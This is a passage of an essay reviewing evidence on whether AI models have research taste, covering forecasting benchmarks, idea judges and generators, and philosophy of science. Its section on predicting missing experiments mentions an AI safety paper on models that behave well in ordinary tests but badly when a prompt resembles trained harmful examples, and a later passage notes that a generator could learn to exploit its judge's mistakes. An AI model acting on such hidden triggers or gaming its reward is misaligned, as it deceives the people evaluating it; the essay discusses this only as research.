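The researcher in the long-document example needs this habit to judge whether a two-point difference is a finding or noise. If repeated runs of the same set-up vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a change that does nothing will appear to help by at least two points about 17% of the time. A researcher who tried 24 such changes, roughly the number of experiments in one of Fable 5.1's attempts, would see about four apparent improvements on average, and might base the rest of the project on them.

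Knowing how much scores vary by chance is a kind of forecasting skill, since it means predicting the range of scores that a repeat would give. The TasteVal prediction test can't detect this skill because forecasters submit only a single number. Two forecasters who both predict a score of 70 get the same error, even if only one of them knows that 68 and 72 would be equally unremarkable. The test leaves out the one kind of prediction that Jaffe and Sherburn observed in the best human attempts. Asking for a probability distribution and scoring it with a proper scoring rule would capture this skill.

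Researchers also have to choose what to measure, but TasteVal normally makes that choice for the models. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data that the models normally used to check their progress. Opus 5.0 had to build its own tests, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be chance. If it is real, some of the model's apparent taste depended on someone else deciding what counted as success.

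### Evidence from human researchers

There is less evidence on whether people who forecast well also choose better experiments. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and nonexperts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 different financial and psychological incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate than the others.

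If citations and rank partly reflect good choices of research, this finding is weak evidence against a close link between forecasting and taste. Citations also depend on the size of a field, co-authors and luck. Forecasting someone else's experiment may not draw on the knowledge that made these academics successful. And people who have built academic careers probably differ less in research skill than people in general.

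DellaVigna and Pope also found that the experts as a group were more accurate than the nonexperts, but no better at ranking the 15 incentives. Choosing the most promising option mainly requires getting the ranking right, so experts can forecast more accurately than nonexperts without being any better at choosing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from the company's own institute, compares people and models only on how well they choose the next step in research. The company looked at real sessions in which its researchers used Claude models to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's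 was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that the models have better judgment than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first set and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so we don't know whether they would have worked.

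The improvement over five months supports TasteVal's finding that models are getting better at choosing experiments. But Anthropic didn't ask for forecasts, so the comparison can't show whether better prediction was the reason. Anthropic could have tested this by also asking each model how likely the researcher's next step was to work. If models that expected the detours to fail also suggested better alternatives, that would suggest the two skills are linked.

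### Improving the forecasts

The most direct way to test whether forecasts affect choices is to improve a model's forecasts, change nothing else and see whether its choices improve. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* comes close to this. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from proposed changes to how an AI model is trained or run, sometimes giving it records of past experiments. They then drew groups of 16 proposals and selected the three in each group with the highest predicted gains.

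Across five research set-ups, records from the same set-up raised the average rank correlation between predictions and results from 0.51 to 0.77. They also reduced the loss from missing the best proposal in a group by an average of 58%. Records from other set-ups cut the average loss by 52% across five set-ups for training language models. In a longer test with 24 selections over eight rounds, starting with records increased the best gain found by 12% to 16%. The selections depended only on the predictions, so the better forecasts must have caused the better choices.

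However, the most accurate forecaster didn't always choose best. In a set-up called Marin, records from elsewhere made the predictions more accurate but the selections slightly worse. Another set-up aimed to make a model generate text faster. There, Opus 5 with records had a tenth of the average error of a simple method that predicts from the most similar past experiments. Yet its selections fell further short of the best proposals, by about 2.5 tokens per second compared with 1.6 for the simple method. A forecaster can have a low average error across all the proposals and still fail to recognise the few best ones.

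Better forecasts also can't help much when the proposals are limited. Foster and colleagues, whose agent used a language model to pick among its own proposals, estimated how much a perfect picker would have gained. At each step they ran all 15 candidates and kept the best, without counting the extra runs against the agent. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.759, on a scale where 1 matches the best published results. The language model's choices had achieved 36% of that gain, or 60% with pilot experiments. So even perfect forecasts of each candidate's score would have left the agent well short of the best published results. A picker that also considered which candidates could lead to better ones later might do better, but it would need longer-range forecasts.

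Foster's team used models with no special training in forecasting. *MLE-World* describes a small model trained on the records of almost 500,000 machine learning programs to predict what a program will output. At each step, a second model wrote four candidate programs and used these predictions to choose between them. Across 17 tasks from past competitions, the best of the basic selection rules raised the second model's average leaderboard position from the 45th percentile to the 52nd. A method that revised programs using the predicted output and skipped many of the runs with high-confidence predictions raised it to the 55th. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit. Their agent, which predicts before it runs anything, improved six times as fast as agents that run every candidate, and its results were 6% better.

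The best basic selection rule in *MLE-World* added a bonus to the predicted scores of programs that the forecaster was less sure would run without errors. In a separate comparison, adding a bonus of this kind raised the average position from the 39th percentile to the 45th. This fits the argument that an uncertain experiment can be worth more than its forecast suggests, although the bonus may also have helped by raising the ranking of good programs that the forecaster had underrated. The forecaster had trained on other programs for the same 17 tasks, so it also had knowledge that the unaided agent lacked.

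These systems show that a forecaster can help choose among proposals, but not that training a model to forecast makes that model design better experiments. No study seems to have tested this yet. Researchers could train one copy of a model to forecast experimental results, rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, and train another copy to read the same experiments and results without forecasting. Both copies could then attempt TasteVal. The second copy is a necessary control because reading thousands of experiments might by itself improve a model's taste. If the first copy needed less computing to reach the same scores, learning to forecast would have made it a better experimenter.

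## Does judging ideas well produce good ideas?

A forecaster can only rank proposals that somebody has already made. Even if the agent built by Foster and colleagues had always picked the best of its own solutions, it would have fallen well short of the best published results. Critics of the prediction view think this problem is general, and that someone could judge ideas extremely well without ever having a good one.

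Oliver Sourbut compares producing ideas to a chef's work of inventing good recipes, and judging ideas to a food critic's work of telling good recipes from bad ones. He counts both abilities as parts of taste and adds that a chef and a critic can create and refine recipes together, perhaps by working against each other. Someone who forecasts accurately would be a good judge of ideas, but it's less clear that forecasting skill would help them produce ideas.

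Part of this dispute is about the word "taste". L Rudolf L counts only picking ideas as taste, so someone who never proposes any could have perfect taste. Tong and colleagues also count proposing ideas, so by their definition that person would have only half of it. Neither definition settles whether people or AI systems that get better at judging ideas will end up with better ideas to work on.

L Rudolf L gives one reason to expect good judgment to produce good ideas, which is that ideas are easy to come by. L Rudolf L once expected having ideas to be a major bottleneck in research, but found that many come with little effort and that the feeling of scarcity usually passes as people get to know a field. Olah similarly estimates that there are tens or hundreds of ideas for each one tried. A defender of the prediction view can therefore reply that researchers should generate many ideas and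 keep the best, which requires good judgment but only mediocre skill at coming up with ideas.

### How much picking the best idea helps

We can work out how far this reply goes. Suppose a researcher has n ideas and a judge gives each one a score. Measure quality and scores in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and they rise together along a straight line) with correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the scores are useless, and if it is 1, they rank the ideas perfectly. An idea that scores one standard deviation above average will then be ρ standard deviations better than average, in expectation. The researcher who picks the top-scored idea can expect to gain

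expected gain = ρ × E[max of n]

where E[max of n] is the average height of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Studies of judges usually report how often a judge picks the better of two ideas. Under the same assumptions, this accuracy depends only on ρ:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The trained system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* scored 64.4% on the pairs that experts also judged, which implies a ρ of about 0.44, and 77% on the full test set (a ρ of about 0.75). On 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, which would imply a ρ of about 0.31. They estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. The table shows how much judges with these accuracies would gain,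 in standard deviations of idea quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

An idea 0.67 standard deviations above average is better than about 75% of the researcher's ideas, and one 1.15 above is better than about 88%. So even a fairly inaccurate judge is useful. Improving the judge can also help more than having more ideas. A judge with 77% accuracy choosing from ten ideas will, on average, pick a slightly better one than a judge with 64.4% accuracy choosing from a hundred.

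These numbers depend on several assumptions. The 64.4% accuracy comes from only 45 pairs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, which would put the gain from ten ideas between nothing and 1.15. Wen's team also used only published ideas and dropped ties, so their pairs may be easier or harder to judge than a researcher's own untested ideas. Their penalty for inconsistent answers lowers the measured accuracy. Finally, their judge predicts which method will win on more benchmarks, while Baig's benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, so a gain in one isn't necessarily a gain in the other.

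The bell-curve assumption may also be wrong. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, most of the gain depends on whether the judge recognises those few, and accuracy on ordinary pairs is poor evidence that the judge will. Even with bell curves, recognising an outstanding idea is hard. Suppose one idea is four standard deviations above average and the other 999 are ordinary. The judge with 64.4% accuracy would pick the outstanding idea about 6% of the time, and the judge with 77% accuracy about 38%.

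### What the judge can't supply

The formula gives only the improvement over the generator's average idea, where the generator is whoever or whatever comes up with the ideas. The full expression is

expected quality of the chosen idea = generator's average + ρ × generator's spread × E[max of n]

Of these terms, only ρ describes the judge. A second researcher might have ideas that are one standard deviation better on average, but be unable to tell good ones from bad. That researcher would still do better by trying the first idea that came to mind than the first researcher would by using the 64.4% judge to choose from ten. The first researcher would need to choose from about 55 ideas to do as well.

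The spread matters because choosing well gains little when the ideas are nearly equal in quality. If the first researcher's ideas varied in quality only half as much, the gain from choosing among ten of them would fall from 0.67 to 0.34, even if the judge ranked them just as accurately. The formula also assumes that the ideas are independent. Wording each of ten ideas in ten ways produces a hundred proposals, but choosing among them gains no more than choosing among the original ten.

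Finally, no judge can pick an idea that the generator never produces. Suppose a language model, asked for experiments on long documents, proposes the filler experiment once in every 1,000 tries on average. Ten tries would have a 1% chance of including it, and 1,000 tries a 63% chance. But if the model never proposes using blank filler, more tries won't help. Whether the defender's reply works in practice depends on how varied the generator's ideas are and whether they include the best ones.

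### Predicting a paper's missing experiments

In July 2026, Dani Roytburg and a co-author described a test of this on LessWrong. They took four AI safety papers, hid every finding except the main one, and asked seven language models to propose the experiments that a complete version of each paper would include. Each model had four attempts, with up to 64 proposals per attempt. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether each proposal was essentially the same as an experiment in the original paper.

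Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper and ten of the twelve in another. They found only two of the seven in a paper about models that behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles the harmful examples they were trained on. They had already found those two when each attempt was limited to four proposals, and they found no others when the limit was raised to 64.

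The other five experiments all concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't learn to show it unprompted. None of the seven models proposed testing this, even though together they made as many as 1,792 proposals for this paper at the largest budget. A better judge of those proposals would still have had no inoculation experiment to choose. When Roytburg revealed one of the five experiments and asked three models for the rest, they sometimes proposed the most similar remaining one, but in 35 attempts they never proposed either of the two less obvious ones.

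A commenter who was building a similar benchmark liked the idea of the test but doubted some of its results. The post had wrongly reported that two models remembered one of the papers, even though it came out after their training data ended. Roytburg accepted the correction and ran a different check, and both agreed that memory probably didn't affect the results. The commenter was more worried that four papers were too few and that better prompts might have improved the models' answers. The commenter also doubted that most papers consist of a headline finding and the experiments needed to support it. Many papers could reasonably have gone in several directions, so it is hard to mark a model down for choosing a different one.

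Some of the models' unmatched proposals look sensible. For the paper on conditional bad behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested giving the model to a tester who hadn't seen the training data, to see whether they could work out what triggers the behaviour. The proposal counted as a miss because the authors hadn't done this. Roytburg's instructions also asked for the experiments the authors had most likely run, so the models may have left out their more unusual ideas.

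### Comparing many proposals with later papers

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, made a similar comparison with whole research communities. They gave language models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

They summarised every paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model judged whether any of the proposals most similar to a paper matched it on each part, and rarer matches counted for more. For comparison, they scored the 2026 human papers against one another in the same way, and these scored only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged about 18% of that human level, which is a score of roughly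 2%. The proposals did somewhat better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level.

Some of this gap could exist because each set of AI proposals contained only 300, while an area had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times more than before. Matches increased slowly and levelled off well below the human level. This is a problem for generating many ideas and keeping the best, at least if the best ideas resemble the ones people had.

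The models were much better at finding a problem that people worked on than at finding the same solution. One of the 2026 papers deals with language models that are divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Loading an expert from slower memory causes a delay. The paper's solution was to retrain the part that selects experts so that it would reuse recently loaded ones. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Another AI proposal did suggest retraining the selector, so the models could come up with the idea, but such matches were rare.

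Other evidence suggests that models produce repetitive ideas. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of AI research starting in October 2024. Each simulated day, the system formed teams of real researchers, chose earlier papers for them to build on, and had GPT-5 write the title and abstract of the paper that might result. It then added these papers to the literature so that later ones could build on them. The simulated papers were less diverse than the ones people wrote over the same period, and they became less novel over the year.

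The simulated papers became less novel mainly because they grew more like each other. When Ajith and colleagues compared them only with the literature from before the simulation, most of the decline in novelty disappeared. The simulated teams and reading lists were more varied than real ones, so the similarity probably arose when GPT-5 wrote the abstracts. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), an account of the same work by the research institute that led it, also identifies this step as the bottleneck. In terms of the formula, a generator like this gives the judge fewer independent ideas to choose from.

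But this narrowness may depend on how people use the models. In the IdeaTaste experiments on machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 33% for diversity of ideas when given only the area. It scored 83% when it had a separate topic for each attempt and could look up earlier proposals, close to the 85% for human papers. Yet its proposals were no more likely to match ideas that people had pursued.

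### Good ideas or typical ones?

Matching what people later published may be a poor test of whether ideas are good, because what researchers choose to work on depends on fashion, funding and what their colleagues are doing. If a hundred laboratories repeated a published test on newer models, a language model that proposed another repeat would match a hundred papers, while one that proposed an excellent experiment nobody had thought of would match none.

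Some results suggest that these tests do reward typical ideas. Of the six models that Zhong and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most human ideas. But in a blind review of a sample of proposals and papers, eleven reviewers gave Llama's proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest human ideas, but its proposals received the highest rating of any model's, 46.9, not far below the 49.5 for human papers. The reviewers rated only 16 proposals per model. Similarly, in Roytburg's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found at least as many hidden experiments as the more capable Claude Fable 5 in each of the four papers.

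Zhong and colleagues argue that the unmatched proposals are worse, not just different. Reviewers rated how likely each idea was to succeed, giving human papers an average score of 71 and AI proposals 50. The gap was 15 points for AI proposals that matched a human paper and 26 points for those that didn't. If the models were finding good directions that people had overlooked, we would expect their unmatched proposals to score at least as well as the matched ones.

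This is fair evidence against the most optimistic reading, but it has some weaknesses. The reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal came from an AI 86% of the time, which may have made them less generous. The matched and unmatched proposals both trailed the human papers by about 11 points in overall rating. Expected success is also a forecast, and the experts who compared pairs of methods for Wen's team made such forecasts no better than chance.

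The comparison also favours people because researchers drop failed ideas before they write their papers, whereas nobody has tested the AI proposals. A fairer test would compare AI proposals with ideas people wrote down before they knew what would work.

Good research also doesn't always need unprecedented ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods in either the models' or the experts' solutions to their research tasks. When success comes from combining known methods, a good judge paired with a generator of conventional ideas may be enough. This pairing would be less useful for experiments like the ones on inoculation prompting, where the valuable step is a connection that the generator never makes.

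### Training the generator with the judge

A judge can also be used to train the generator, which may help more than picking from the generator's ideas. Reinforcement learning with the judge's scores as the reward makes ideas like the high-scoring ones more likely. With repeated training, an idea the generator once had 1 time in 1,000 can become common, and the generator can then reach ideas it would almost never have had before. If this works, a good judge can improve a mediocre generator, and the objection to the prediction view is much weaker.

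In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, published in March 2026, Tong and colleagues tested whether judging ideas well helps produce good ones. They first trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers, rewarding a judge when it correctly named the paper with more citations. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, so the judge couldn't do well by picking the older paper or the more popular field. Citations may not show an idea's worth, however. Training raised the accuracy of the judge they went on to use, a small 4-billion-parameter model, from 58.1% to 77.3%.

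They then used this judge to train a larger model to propose research ideas. The generator took the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote several proposals for follow-up research. The judge compared every proposal with every other, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. After training on 4,000 papers, the generator's ideas beat those it produced before this training for 81.5% of 200 test papers. For another 200 papers, published later than any in the training set, the figure was 83.0%.

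Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the winning ideas by majority vote, based on which had the higher potential impact. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The result therefore shows that training with one AI judge produced ideas that other AI judges preferred, but not that the ideas would work or that scientists would find them valuable.

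The graders may simply share the judge's preferences. To check how much the citation training mattered, Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with the judge as it was before that training. This generator's ideas still beat the untrained generator's for 73.0% of the test papers. Equally good generators would each win half the time, so nearly three quarters of the improvement over that baseline came without citation training. The generator may have learned mainly to write proposals that language models find impressive.

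But training the judge does seem to have helped. It raised the generator's win rate from 73.0% to 81.5% on the first set of test papers and from 70.5% to 83.0% on the later set. These differences are the best evidence so far that a better judge can produce a better generator. The trained generator also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from the three grading models, up from 30.3% before training. If those models tended to favour their own ideas, that would have lowered the generator's win rate.

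Impressive proposals don't always lead to good results. In the IdeaTaste reviews, AI proposals were only 4 points behind human papers on presentation but 20 points behind on expected success. A grader who reads only a title and abstract could easily miss the larger gap. Zhong and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, language models' ideas started with an advantage over people's, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out.

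Wen's team have suggested using their judge, which predicts experimental results instead of citations, to train idea generators. The reward would then depend more closely on whether ideas work, but a generator could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by regularly running the proposals that their predictor rated highest and updating the predictor with the results. Tong's judge was not updated in this way while it was training the generator.

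## Can forecasts tell which problems are worth posing?

A generator trained on a judge's scores learns to produce ideas that the judge scores highly. Tong and colleagues trained their judge to score ideas higher if they attract citations, while Wen's team trained theirs to score methods higher if they win on benchmarks. Someone had to choose those standards and pose the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, gave every model a problem they had already chosen.

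### Framing a problem

A forecast needs a question with defined outcomes. Framing a problem creates that question by deciding what needs explaining, what to measure and which explanations to compare. The researcher in the long-document example asks whether length or distracting content causes the wrong answers. Suppose the errors actually depend on how many other passages the model could mistake for the relevant one. Longer documents tend to have more of these passages, and so do documents full of distracting content, so both explanations would look partly right. A good forecaster could predict the results of all five experiments without thinking to count confusable passages. A researcher who did think of it would ask new questions, such as whether a short document with ten confusable passages is harder than a long one with none.

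Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates the same objection with the history of physics. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had separate laws for different electric and magnetic effects. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with a few equations. These also implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, including the then-undetected low-frequency waves that became the basis for radio. The essay argues that a computer trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly but "would never have found radio".

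The essay is right if the computer can predict only the kinds of measurement people were already making, such as the current in a coil. But suppose it could accurately predict what any apparatus would do if someone built it. Someone in 1870 could have asked it whether a large spark on one side of a room would make a tiny spark jump across a gap in a loop of wire on the other side. The computer would have predicted the tiny spark 17 years before Heinrich Hertz did the experiment.

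A perfect predictor could have found radio only if someone had asked it the right question. Asking about every possible apparatus would have been impractical, because an apparatus with ten parts, each chosen from 20 types, can take about ten trillion forms. Someone would also have had to recognise which results were interesting. Maxwell's equations gave physicists a reason to look for waves.

Forecasts can also expose a bad framing. The essay describes how William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found more of them at low elevations, where he thought noxious air collected. Low districts actually had more deaths because they were closer to the contaminated Thames. Someone using elevation could have predicted quite well where cholera would strike next, but Farr's theory would have failed to predict whether cleaner water would protect a household at the same elevation. John Snow investigated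 this in the 1850s by comparing households on the same streets that bought water from different companies. A forecaster would have learned that the framing was wrong only after someone thought to ask about water.

### Forecasting which concepts will be fruitful

A defender of the prediction view can reply that people should forecast the success of new concepts as well as measurements. In 1905, Hendrik Lorentz's and Albert Einstein's theories explained the known measurements about equally well. Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium that most physicists thought light needed to travel through, while Einstein did without it. Einstein's theory proved far more fruitful, leading for example to the equivalence of mass and energy. A forecast of which theory most physicists would be using in 20 years could have separated the two, even though forecasts of the known measurements couldn't.

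This is a good reply for concepts that somebody has already proposed, but the most important consequences of a new concept are often impossible to ask about in advance. Nobody in 1905 could have asked whether relativity would help explain the energy released by splitting atomic nuclei, because physicists didn't discover the nucleus until 1911. People could only have asked something vaguer, such as whether the theory would have important consequences that nobody had thought of yet, and someone would later have had to judge whether it did.

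Successful new frameworks are also rare, so a forecaster can score well without recognising any. If one in 1,000 succeeds, someone who gives every framework a 0.1% chance will get an average Brier score of about 0.001, very close to a perfect 0, without distinguishing the successful one from the rest.

Some fruitful frameworks contain bad predictions. Charles Darwin proposed that cells shed tiny particles that carry traits to offspring. He was wrong, but biologists still accept natural selection. Anyone who judged Darwin's work by that prediction would have badly underrated it.

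### What makes a problem significant?

Philosophers of science have disagreed about how well scientists can foresee which problems matter. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that to see a problem is to sense something hidden that others don't yet suspect. This kind of foreknowledge supports the prediction view less than it seems to, because Polanyi also held that we know more than we can tell, and nobody can score a forecast that the forecaster can't state.

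In a 1977 essay on how scientists choose between theories, Thomas Kuhn listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Unlike simplicity, fruitfulness is judged largely by forecasting. Kuhn argued that scientists who accept all five can still weigh them differently, and that no formula settles the choice between theories. Two physicists in 1905 could therefore have agreed on every forecast about Einstein's theory and still disagreed about whether to work on it. Kuhn thought such disagreement was useful because a field spreads its risks when its members pursue different theories.

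Philip Kitcher gave people's interests a larger role in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), comparing science to map-making, where what belongs on a map depends on what its users want to do. A good example, which Asimov Press' essay uses to make a different point, is the map of the London Underground. Until 1933, it showed stations in their true positions, which made the centre an unreadable tangle. Harry Beck's replacement was less accurate about distances but much more useful to passengers, so skill at predicting distances would not by itself have given anyone a reason to draw it.

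If Kitcher is right, researchers couldn't tell which problems are significant even if they knew how every experiment would turn out, unless they also knew what people want or need from the answers. People's wants conflict, so someone would have to decide whose count, even if a defender of forecasting treated those wants as one more thing to forecast.

### Better designs without better questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a test of whether AI models can both pick good questions and design good studies. It is named after James Snyder, a leading political scientist who had been Hall's adviser. Hall and Myers asked each of 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 15 times to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.

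AI graders and doctoral students in American politics then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

The models' designs improved suddenly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released since January 2026 to Snyder's. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though the two groups may differ in many other ways. Newer models looked for natural experiments, where circumstances happen to create comparable groups.

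The questions improved much less. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design but less than half on the importance of its questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder on questions. This is fairly direct evidence that tactical taste can improve without strategic taste improving as much, although the test didn't measure the models' forecasting ability.

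Natural experiments exist for only some questions, so a model that proposes only clean designs may end up with minor questions. Snyder faced the same constraint, but Snyder's papers are the successes of a long career, while each model's proposals were 15 attempts at a single prompt.

Hall and Myers raise a more basic doubt, because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. They suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful target in political science, or that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with blind grading unless the graders could guess which proposals came from a model. That is possible, since the reviewers in the IdeaTaste study guessed correctly 86% of the time. The first suggestion needs qualifying too, because the models would have won about half the comparisons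 on questions if the graders had chosen at random. A model that consistently lost must have faced some shared preference, perhaps one held by the AI graders or one too weak to show up as agreement among the students.

AI agents also tend toward conventional problems when they have more freedom and more time. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks on themes chosen by people but picked their own hypotheses and designs. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of recent human papers. The agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity, but many tested small variations on existing benchmarks. Selection may explain some of the gap, because the agents published 936 studies, whereas people often drop a project that turns out not to be new.

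### Choosing a project's next direction

If experts can't agree on the best question, one alternative is to test whether models make the same choices as the researchers who know a project best. Trehan and Chopra tried this in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. For each of 19 recent machine learning papers, they showed eight models the project's goal, the hypotheses it had tested and the results. The models then chose between two next steps, one that the project's researchers had recommended and one from the future plans in a similar paper.

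The models judged each of the 80 pairs twice, once in each order. Depending on the model, they picked the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. On the remaining pairs, their choice changed with the order.

Ten people who tried 23 of the pairs chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the models'. Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed with the authors most often, chose their direction on 76% of single showings, counting inconsistent answers as half right.

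Trehan and Chopra treat the authors' choice as a preference, not as the correct answer, because the alternative was a real plan from related work that could have been better. Another reason for caution is that in 64 of the 80 pairs, the text of the authors' direction was more similar to the project description than the alternative was. A simple program that always chose the more similar text would therefore have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models, without judging what was worth doing.

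One case shows how predicting a choice can differ from making it. A project had built a system of AI agents for scientists, which passed requests to the right agent 90% of the time. When asked what the project should do next, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make the agents more reliable on long tasks, because at 90% per step a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time. When asked what the authors would choose, it switched to improving the software that coordinates the agents, which they had recommended. The second answer would have scored higher for agreement with the authors, but the first may well have been better advice.

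### Citations as a stand-in for worth

Forecasting how much a problem is worth requires a measurable stand-in for worth. Tong and colleagues use citations. They define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect over all future years, though in practice they have to use the citations it has received so far. Their most accurate trained judge, a 30-billion-parameter model, picked the more cited of two papers 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, the best model they tested but had not trained themselves.

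The judge also predicted outcomes it hadn't trained on. It picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs and the one that got more attention online in 86.3%. All three measures may reflect some underlying quality, or papers on fashionable topics may just do well on all of them. To reduce the influence of prestige and topic, Tong's team also tested pairs of papers by the same computer scientist and pairs on similar topics. Training still improved their judges' accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

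Mahajan and colleagues found citations much harder to predict within one narrow subject. For *TastyBench*, they started with 200 papers from early 2024 that had at least 20 citations, and kept 38 on using reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. They ranked these papers by how quickly citations accumulated over 15 months. Models from 2025 read a paragraph about each paper's approach, without its results, and predicted the ranking poorly. They did about as poorly whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations faster. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the real one. Mahajan and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, and they warn that citations may partly measure the authors' prestige or access to computing.

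A perfect forecaster of citations would know which papers other researchers will use, argue with or feel obliged to mention. This is useful, especially to someone who wants to build tools for a field. But the forecaster wouldn't know which of those papers people cite mainly to criticise, or which results matter to patients or engineers who never write papers. Citations also can't measure the value of a project that nobody carried out.

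A forecast's time limit also matters, because some good work goes unrecognised for years. Polanyi's own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, published during the First World War, conflicted with what physicists then believed about the forces between molecules, and chemists accepted it only decades later. Someone rewarded for predicting its citations over the first ten years would have done well by predicting few.

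### Journal decisions and experts' preferences

Gong, Li and Zhou argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that journal decisions are a better record of judgment than citations, because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on authors' connections. They turned recent papers in eight fields into short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. Models then had to guess which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. This task comes closer than citation prediction to testing whether the question was worth asking.

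After training on thousands of earlier papers from the same field, the best models guessed the tier correctly from 55.0% of the time in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Random guessing would score 25%. In management, 48 editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where they didn't tie, compared with 59.2% for the best trained model on all the pitches. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, and six of them put no papers in the lowest tier.

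Gong and colleagues think their models learned more than superficial cues, because untrained models performed close to chance. But training could also have taught the models which cues matter, such as the theories that top journals favor in an introduction. The training also goes out of date quickly. In management, a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on more recent papers. It also put about 50% too many papers in the top tier. The researchers attribute this to rising standards at the journals.

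Someone who could predict journal decisions perfectly would know what editors and reviewers now consider important. They would have learned little about questions that fall between fields, and nothing about papers that every journal rejected, because all the examples came from published work. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation of the work, not its true quality.

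For TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score proposals from 1 to 5. A Claude model wrote the 135 proposals. The benchmark's 92 pairs include only those where one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

Baig's team estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% figure is rough because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team had to compare scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The researchers also had the benefit of discussion, which the models didn't.

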